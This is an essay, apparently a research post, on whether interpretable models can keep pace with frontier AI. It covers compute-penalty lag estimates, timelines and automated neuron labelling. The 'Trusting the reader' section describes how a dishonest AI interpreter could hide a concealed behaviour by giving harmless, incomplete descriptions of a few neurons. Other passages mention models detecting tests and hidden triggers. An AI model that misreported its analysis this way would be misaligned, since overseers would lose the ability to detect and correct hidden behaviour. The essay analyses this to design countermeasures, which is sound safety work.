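Most of these differences are within the margin of error. The models also rely on different information. Scrambling one variable, an outside estimate of the borrower's risk, raised the boosted trees' loss by 18% but logistic regression's by only 2%.

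*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) explains why some of the good models should be simple. If every complex model has a simple one nearby that behaves almost identically, and the good models fill a large region of the space of complex models, then that region must contain simple models too. Later work by the same group identified noise as one cause of large Rashomon sets (sets of models that perform about equally well). Two borrowers with identical records may behave differently, so a model complicated enough to fit every past case has partly memorised chance events and will do worse on new cases. The developer therefore has to simplify the model, and many simple models then do about equally well.

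Rudin also has an answer to the decision-tree example, at least for tabular data. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and went on to invent the random forest. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that the B applies to CART, Breiman's 1984 program, rather than to trees in general. CART picks one test at a time and never revisits a choice. On a standard test dataset, it produced a tree with 16 leaves and 69.4% accuracy. GOSDT, a newer program that searches for the best balance of accuracy and size, found one with nine leaves and 73.2% accuracy. A poor result may therefore come from the search method rather than the readable form, as it did when Friedman and colleagues could write accurate programs by hand that training failed to find.

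### Which kinds of data

The evidence for Rudin's view is strongest for noisy tables, such as those used to predict loan defaults, repeat offences and hospital readmissions. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) compared models on regression datasets, where the model predicts a number. The explainable boosting machine, a readable model that adds up a curve for each feature and for some pairs of features, ranked above XGBoost, a leading black-box program. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 real tables. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression led on regression tasks, while methods that search for the sparsest model took much longer to train.

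Even on tables, readable models sometimes perform worse than black boxes. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box had an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for a readable additive model. *XNNTab* (2025) compared models on seven tables by F1 score. The best black box beat a decision tree by 0.016 on one table and by 0.19 on another. A neural network designed to be readable did much better than the tree, and came within about 0.02 of the best black box on six of the seven tables. So for a noisy table, it is a good first assumption that readability won't reduce performance, but checking this still requires training both kinds of model.

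The 2021 survey by Rudin and colleagues says that readable networks match black boxes on even the hardest image benchmarks, but that "readable" means something different for images. Such a network may show that part of a new picture resembles part of a training picture, but the layers that calculate the resemblance are still an ordinary network. A reader can therefore follow much less of the calculation than in a decision tree with seven leaves, where they can follow every step.

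Nobody has shown anything similar for language. Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate both vision and language, and attributes this to a lack of noise, since a picture of a chair always contains a chair. That explanation fits vision better than language models, because the next word in a text is often unpredictable. A likelier reason is that the other condition fails. No known class of simple models comes close to doing what a large language model does, and with trillions of words to learn from, a complex model can pick up real patterns that would be lost in the noise of a small tabular dataset.

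Madsen and colleagues apply the Rashomon set to language models more modestly. Many networks could reach the same loss with different internal workings, and training with labelled concepts is meant to select one whose workings are partly readable. This is reasonable, but having many equally good networks doesn't guarantee that any is readable throughout.

Rudin's argument also applies only to training a new model on real data. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues point out that a converted model has to imitate one particular network, whose answers contain no noise. If the network scores two nearly identical borrowers differently, a faithful copy must do so too, even if the difference is only an accident of training. A simple model trained on the borrowers' records doesn't have to reproduce that difference. A bank with an unreadable credit model would therefore usually do better to train a readable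 one on its original data than to convert the model it has.

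## Whether the methods can keep pace with AI capabilities

Researchers who want to read the most capable language models have to keep up with AI progress, because developers keep replacing those models with better ones. A bank that replaces its credit model with a small decision tree doesn't have this problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warns that the gap may widen as models grow.

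The argument that readable methods will arrive too late combines five claims:

- A readable model takes more compute than an ordinary model of equal capability.
- Somebody then has to read it, which is slow work that few people can do.
- The results so far cover narrow behaviours and leave most of each model unexplained.
- Companies earn too little from readability to pay for it.
- Extremely capable AI may be only a year or two away.

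These claims don't apply equally to every method. Extra compute is mainly a problem for weight-sparse models, while slow reading affects nearly every method.

### Turning a compute penalty into years

Suppose a developer trains an ordinary model and a readable one at the same time, with the same amount of compute. If the compute penalty is $P$, the readable model is only as capable as an ordinary model trained with $1/P$ of that compute. The frontier passed that point some years earlier. If frontier compute grows by a factor of $g$ every year, it grows by $g^L$ in $L$ years, so the lag is the value of $L$ for which $g^L = P$:

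$$L = \frac{\ln P}{\ln g}$$

The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. At fivefold a year, compute grows 125-fold in three years, so a 100-fold penalty means a lag of slightly less than three years.

| Yearly growth in compute | Lag with a 10-fold penalty | Lag with a 100-fold penalty | Lag with a 1,000-fold penalty |
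|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | 5.0 years | 7.5 years |
| 4-fold | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 5-fold | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

The 2.5-fold row is based on the growth in AI chip sales. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips forever, so growth in frontier compute may eventually slow to something like this rate. The readable model would still be 100-fold behind the frontier, but the lag in years would be longer because the frontier would have taken longer to cover that distance.

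Because the lag grows with the logarithm of the penalty, even a very large penalty means a lag of years rather than decades. At fivefold annual growth, each halving of the penalty shortens the lag by about five months.

### When the lag grows

With a constant penalty of 100 and fivefold growth, a readable model would be 2.9 years behind in 2030 and still 2.9 years behind in 2040. If the penalty starts at $P_0$ and grows by a factor of $h$ every year, the lag after $t$ years is

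$$L(t) = \frac{\ln P_0 + t \ln h}{\ln g}$$

so it increases by the same amount each year. If the penalty grows as fast as compute does, the lag increases by a full year every year, and readable models never improve.

Better training algorithms could make the penalty grow. They let developers do more with the same chips, so forecasters often combine growth in computation and in algorithmic efficiency into one quantity, effective compute. Epoch AI's fivefold figure covers only the calculations the chips perform. If algorithms also doubled in efficiency every year, effective compute would grow tenfold a year. A 100-fold penalty would then mean a lag of two years, provided readable models benefited just as much. If they didn't benefit at all, the penalty would double every year, and after five years it would be 3,200-fold and the lag would be 3.5 years.

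Tests on small models could easily miss this. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new algorithms help little at small scale and much more at large scale. In an example with invented numbers, a mixture of experts improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of $10^{20}$ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of $10^{25}$. A readable design that couldn't use a mixture of experts would then have a penalty 3.6 times as large in the big run as in the small one.

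There is little evidence on real penalties. Guide Labs found no sign that the penalty was growing in its small concept models, and Gao and colleagues haven't published how the penalty for weight-sparse models changes with scale.

### The budget behind the formula

The formula assumes that somebody trains the readable model with as much compute as a frontier model, and nobody has come close. Steerling-8B took about $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations to train. Our World in Data lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as the model with the highest estimated training compute, at about $9.4 \times 10^{26}$ operations, or roughly 12,000 times as much. At fivefold growth per year, Steerling is almost six years behind in raw compute, before any penalty for readability. The gap in ability may be smaller, because Steerling could use newer algorithms and data than models had six years ago.

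Keeping the lag constant is also expensive. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, so a project building readable models would have to raise its spending just as fast. A university group with a fixed budget can rely only on cheaper chips, whose performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Frontier compute grows fivefold a year, so the group falls another nine months behind every year. Cheaper chips alone would take more than eleven years to make up for a 100-fold compute penalty.

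### Reading the model

A trained weight-sparse model is still a list of numbers that people have to interpret, so understanding lags further behind than capability. If the model reaches a given level of capability $L$ years after an ordinary model, and reading it takes another $R$ years, people will understand it $L + R$ years after the ordinary model reached that level. With a 100-fold penalty and two years of reading, the total lag is 4.9 years.

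Human reading is far too slow to keep pace with AI capabilities. Even a simple sparse circuit took Gao and colleagues about a researcher-day. Goodfire, a startup that builds interpretability tools, guessed in its 2025 essay *On Optimism for Interpretability* that the world had fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers. At one neuron per person per day, 150 people working 250 days a year would need more than six years to read the 239,616 MLP neurons of Gemma-2-2B. By then this small model would be obsolete, and they still would not know how its neurons work together.

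Hiring more researchers would help, but no plausible number would be enough to keep pace. Either people have to read much less of each model, or AI has to do most of the reading.

### Who would pay for it

Companies have little commercial reason to build weight-sparse models, which take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. A developer with enough compute for a frontier model could use it to train a readable model, but that model would only match the developer's own product from three years earlier.

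The market for tools that interpret ordinary models looks much better. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Goodfire expects customers to use such tools to find the cause of unwanted behaviour, check decisions in medicine and finance, and extract discoveries from scientific models. One of its examples is a 2025 update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. OpenAI's expert testers had noticed before the release that the model felt wrong, but they had no way to find the cause.

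Commercial interest is therefore a reason to expect faster progress, but a company's needs differ somewhat from those of someone checking whether a model is hiding its intentions. The company needs to understand a fault well enough to fix it, while the checker has to look for behaviour that no customer has complained about.

### The time that may remain

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its forecasts in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather keep its AI researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

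Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their methods give dates for the superhuman researcher from February 2027 to the middle of 2028.

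These forecasts could easily change again. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines than before, and even its most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Such a low probability suggests that either the model was wrong or METR's estimate is too high. METR itself wouldn't have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

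The same group arrived at a slower estimate when it checked its scenario *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. This estimate is less independent than a forecast from outside the group would be, and it predates METR's estimate.

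The lag formula shows what readable models could achieve by these dates, if somebody started spending a frontier budget on them immediately:

| Date | Equivalent frontier model, 100-fold penalty | Equivalent frontier model, 1,000-fold penalty |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | Early 2025 | Autumn 2023 |
| Middle of 2029 | Summer 2026 | Early 2025 |

On the shorter forecast, the best readable model would be at the level of early 2025 AI at most when the first AI that can replace human researchers arrives, and nobody would have read it yet. Tegmark hopes that very advanced systems will export their own knowledge as code, but that too could happen only after those systems exist.

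If AI speeds up progress, a readable model with a constant compute penalty will trail the frontier by fewer years but by just as much capability. Suppose the penalty is 100-fold. If growth in effective compute rises from fivefold to 25-fold a year, the lag falls from 2.9 years to 1.4, but people also have half as long to read the model before the frontier advances by a given amount.

Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause frontier development or slow it substantially. A pause would let readable models catch up. If frontier training stopped and the readable project's compute kept growing fivefold a year, it would overcome a 100-fold compute penalty in 2.9 years. At 2.5-fold growth, that would take five years.

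### A readable model one generation behind

Leo Gao considers the 100- to 1,000-fold figure quite pessimistic because his team put little effort into efficiency. Cutting the penalty from 100-fold to 10-fold would shorten the lag from 2.9 years to 1.4, which is still too long to meet a 2027 deadline.

Gao's more important point is that a readable model can be valuable without being at the frontier. He describes a 100-fold gap as about one generation of GPT models. He thinks that if aliens gave humans a readable GPT-4, or even GPT-3, without explaining how to build another, it would be extremely useful for developing a theory of intelligence. Thane Ruthenis agrees, and describes the best case as discovering that the model divides cleanly into a model of the world, a planner and a place for goals. Developers could then build those parts separately and choose the goals themselves, though Ruthenis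 thinks this exact result is too much to hope for.

How much such a model would reveal about its successors depends on whether they share its mechanisms. Gao and colleagues think it plausible that transformers of all sizes, sparse and dense, learn the same basic patterns of circuits. If so, researchers could learn the patterns in a readable model and search for them in a frontier one. Induction heads support the idea of shared patterns, since they occur in both tiny transformers and real language models.

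Simple patterns are the easiest case, however. If GPT-3 can't recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour, researchers can't learn how a model does this from a readable version of GPT-3. The abilities that most worry safety researchers tend to appear in the newest models, so a readable model one generation behind will probably lack some of them.

### Converting only what matters for safety

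Another option is to interpret only the behavior that matters most for safety. Gao and colleagues suggest bridging a sparse model to a frontier model only on safety-relevant text, which would make low coverage a deliberate choice. This would certainly take less compute, but nobody has measured how much less, and the existing bridges connect four-layer models.

Choosing the text is difficult. Researchers can collect examples of deception they recognise, but a model may behave deceptively in situations unlike any of them. Deception also draws on general abilities, such as remembering what the user knows and planning several steps ahead. A sparse model that includes all of these may not be very narrow, while one that leaves them out may explain only how the original model produces deceptive-sounding text.

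A bridge also fits only the model it was trained on, so the work has to start again for each new model. Conversion is therefore useful before release only if it takes weeks rather than years. The approach looks promising for behaviours that researchers already know about and can reliably trigger, such as refusing dangerous requests. It is much less suited to finding out whether a model has dangerous behaviour that nobody has seen.

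### Letting AI do the reading

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers don't need to convert networks. He had earlier helped establish the view that networks are tangled. One of the best-known examples was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that responded to both cats and cars. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

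Cammarata explains most such cases by arguing that neurons grow like branches. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it detected two unrelated things, but one developed from the other. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

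He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, about 90% of neurons have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. A 2023 project he started at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain GPT-2's neurons and found only about 1.7% interpretable. He calls the new figures preliminary, and they depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

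If Cammarata is right, the lag is only the time it takes to read the model. Reading an existing model doesn't require training another one, so the compute penalty is 1, and its logarithm is zero.

A companion paper gives the idea a proper test. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents run experiments on the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer model with 35 billion weights, and describe each neuron in words. Other tests then checked whether the descriptions were any use:

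- **Detection.** A language model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was 95% accurate at telling such passages from random text.
- **Simulation.** A language model used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token. Substituting these predictions for the real activations, where the neuron fires strongly, undid 73% of the restorable damage from switching the neuron off.
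- **Writing.** A language model wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

This is impressive for a model of that size, and the simulation test is much more demanding than checking whether a label sounds right. But random text is an easy comparison, since a neuron for Colorado place names has little to do with most passages. The descriptions also work best for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, but making up for that increase would take about 60% more compute if loss falls with compute as slowly as it did in Guide Labs' small models.

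Critics doubt that labelling neurons amounts to understanding a model. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes its conclusion. In the same article, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings.

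Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Researchers can describe many neurons well, but they have very few accounts of how thousands of them combine to produce an answer. They also need to explain the attention heads.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a LessWrong response, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the method works on their unpublished architectures, but expects at least some of it to transfer. Cammarata reports similar results for Kimi K3, a much larger open model, so size alone doesn't seem to be the obstacle.

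### Does automated reading speed up with capability?

Labour may stop being the bottleneck if the supply of AI readers grows faster than the number of weights to read. Jason Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of the chips grew 2.6-fold. If interpretability kept the same share of that capacity, automated reading could also grow 4.6-fold a year. The number of weights normally grows more slowly than training compute, because developers use part of the extra compute to train on more text.

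More capable AI models are also better at interpreting neural networks, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found with descriptions of individual weights. Goodfire argued for similar reasons in a 2025 essay that automation will let interpretability tools keep up with the most advanced models.

But the same AI speeds up work on capabilities. If it makes both kinds of research 1.7 times faster, interpretability takes less time but is no closer to catching up. Automated reading closes the gap only if AI helps interpretability more than it helps capabilities. It might, because experiments on a finished model need little compute and agents can run thousands in parallel, while testing a new training method may take a large training run. On the other hand, capabilities research has the advantage that better performance is easy to measure, whereas it is much harder to measure whether an explanation of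 a whole model is right.

Gao and colleagues suspect that automated interpretability is limited mainly by a shortage of good units for explaining a model, and suggest that sparse circuits might supply them. An agent studying a tangled network can produce millions of accurate but useless observations. This is less of a problem if neurons turn out to be good enough units. Otherwise, making models readable and automating their interpretation will each depend on the other.

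### Trusting the reader

An AI capable enough to explain a frontier model may itself be a frontier model, with the same unknown flaws. This matters less if people can check its work.

Methods for describing single neurons can keep pace with AI capabilities, because an ordinary program can score how well a description predicts the neuron's activations. Researchers therefore don't have to trust the agent that wrote the description. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan similarly lets an untrusted AI write proofs, which a proof checker then verifies. A verified proof covers every input the specification allows, whereas a test of a neuron's description covers only a sample.

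A dishonest reader could exploit that. Suppose 20 of a model's 500,000 neurons take part in a hidden behaviour. If the reader described the other neurons perfectly and gave harmless, incomplete descriptions of those 20, the average score would fall by at most 0.004 percentage points. If the behaviour is rare, even the scores for those 20 neurons might look normal. A summary, such as a report that nothing in the 500,000 descriptions suggests deception, is even harder to check, because no simple program can score it and people can't read all the descriptions themselves.

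Developers could reduce the risk by planting a hidden behaviour in a test model to see whether the reader finds it, or by comparing reports from models built by different companies. They could also use an older model that they have more reason to trust, but it would be a weaker reader and might miss more, so the methods would again lag behind the models they are meant to explain. A capable reader might still recognise when it is being tested, but together these measures would make careless or accidental errors much easier to catch, and those are likely to be more common than deliberate deception.

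### Uses for a method that lags

A readable model can help with trust even if it is years behind the newest models. If people could read a model with the abilities of early 2025, they could use it to check a newer model's outputs or the descriptions written by a newer reader. It would miss things that only a stronger model could detect, but people would have better reason to trust its results. Weight-sparse models are expensive to run, so using one this way would be more practical if it checked only the most important actions.

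Small readable models are already useful for testing other methods. Researchers who know a sparse model's circuits could have automated readers search for them, without giving the readers the answers, and count how many they find. This test wouldn't require a frontier lab's budget, and it would show whether neuron descriptions are enough to understand a mechanism. Readable models can also do jobs that don't need the newest AI capabilities, as simple models already do for loan decisions.

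A method that lags behind AI capabilities can't show that a particular frontier model is safe. A separately trained readable model may share general mechanisms with the frontier model, but it won't contain a hidden trigger that the frontier model learned from its own training data. Finding the trigger requires examining the frontier model itself before the developer replaces it.
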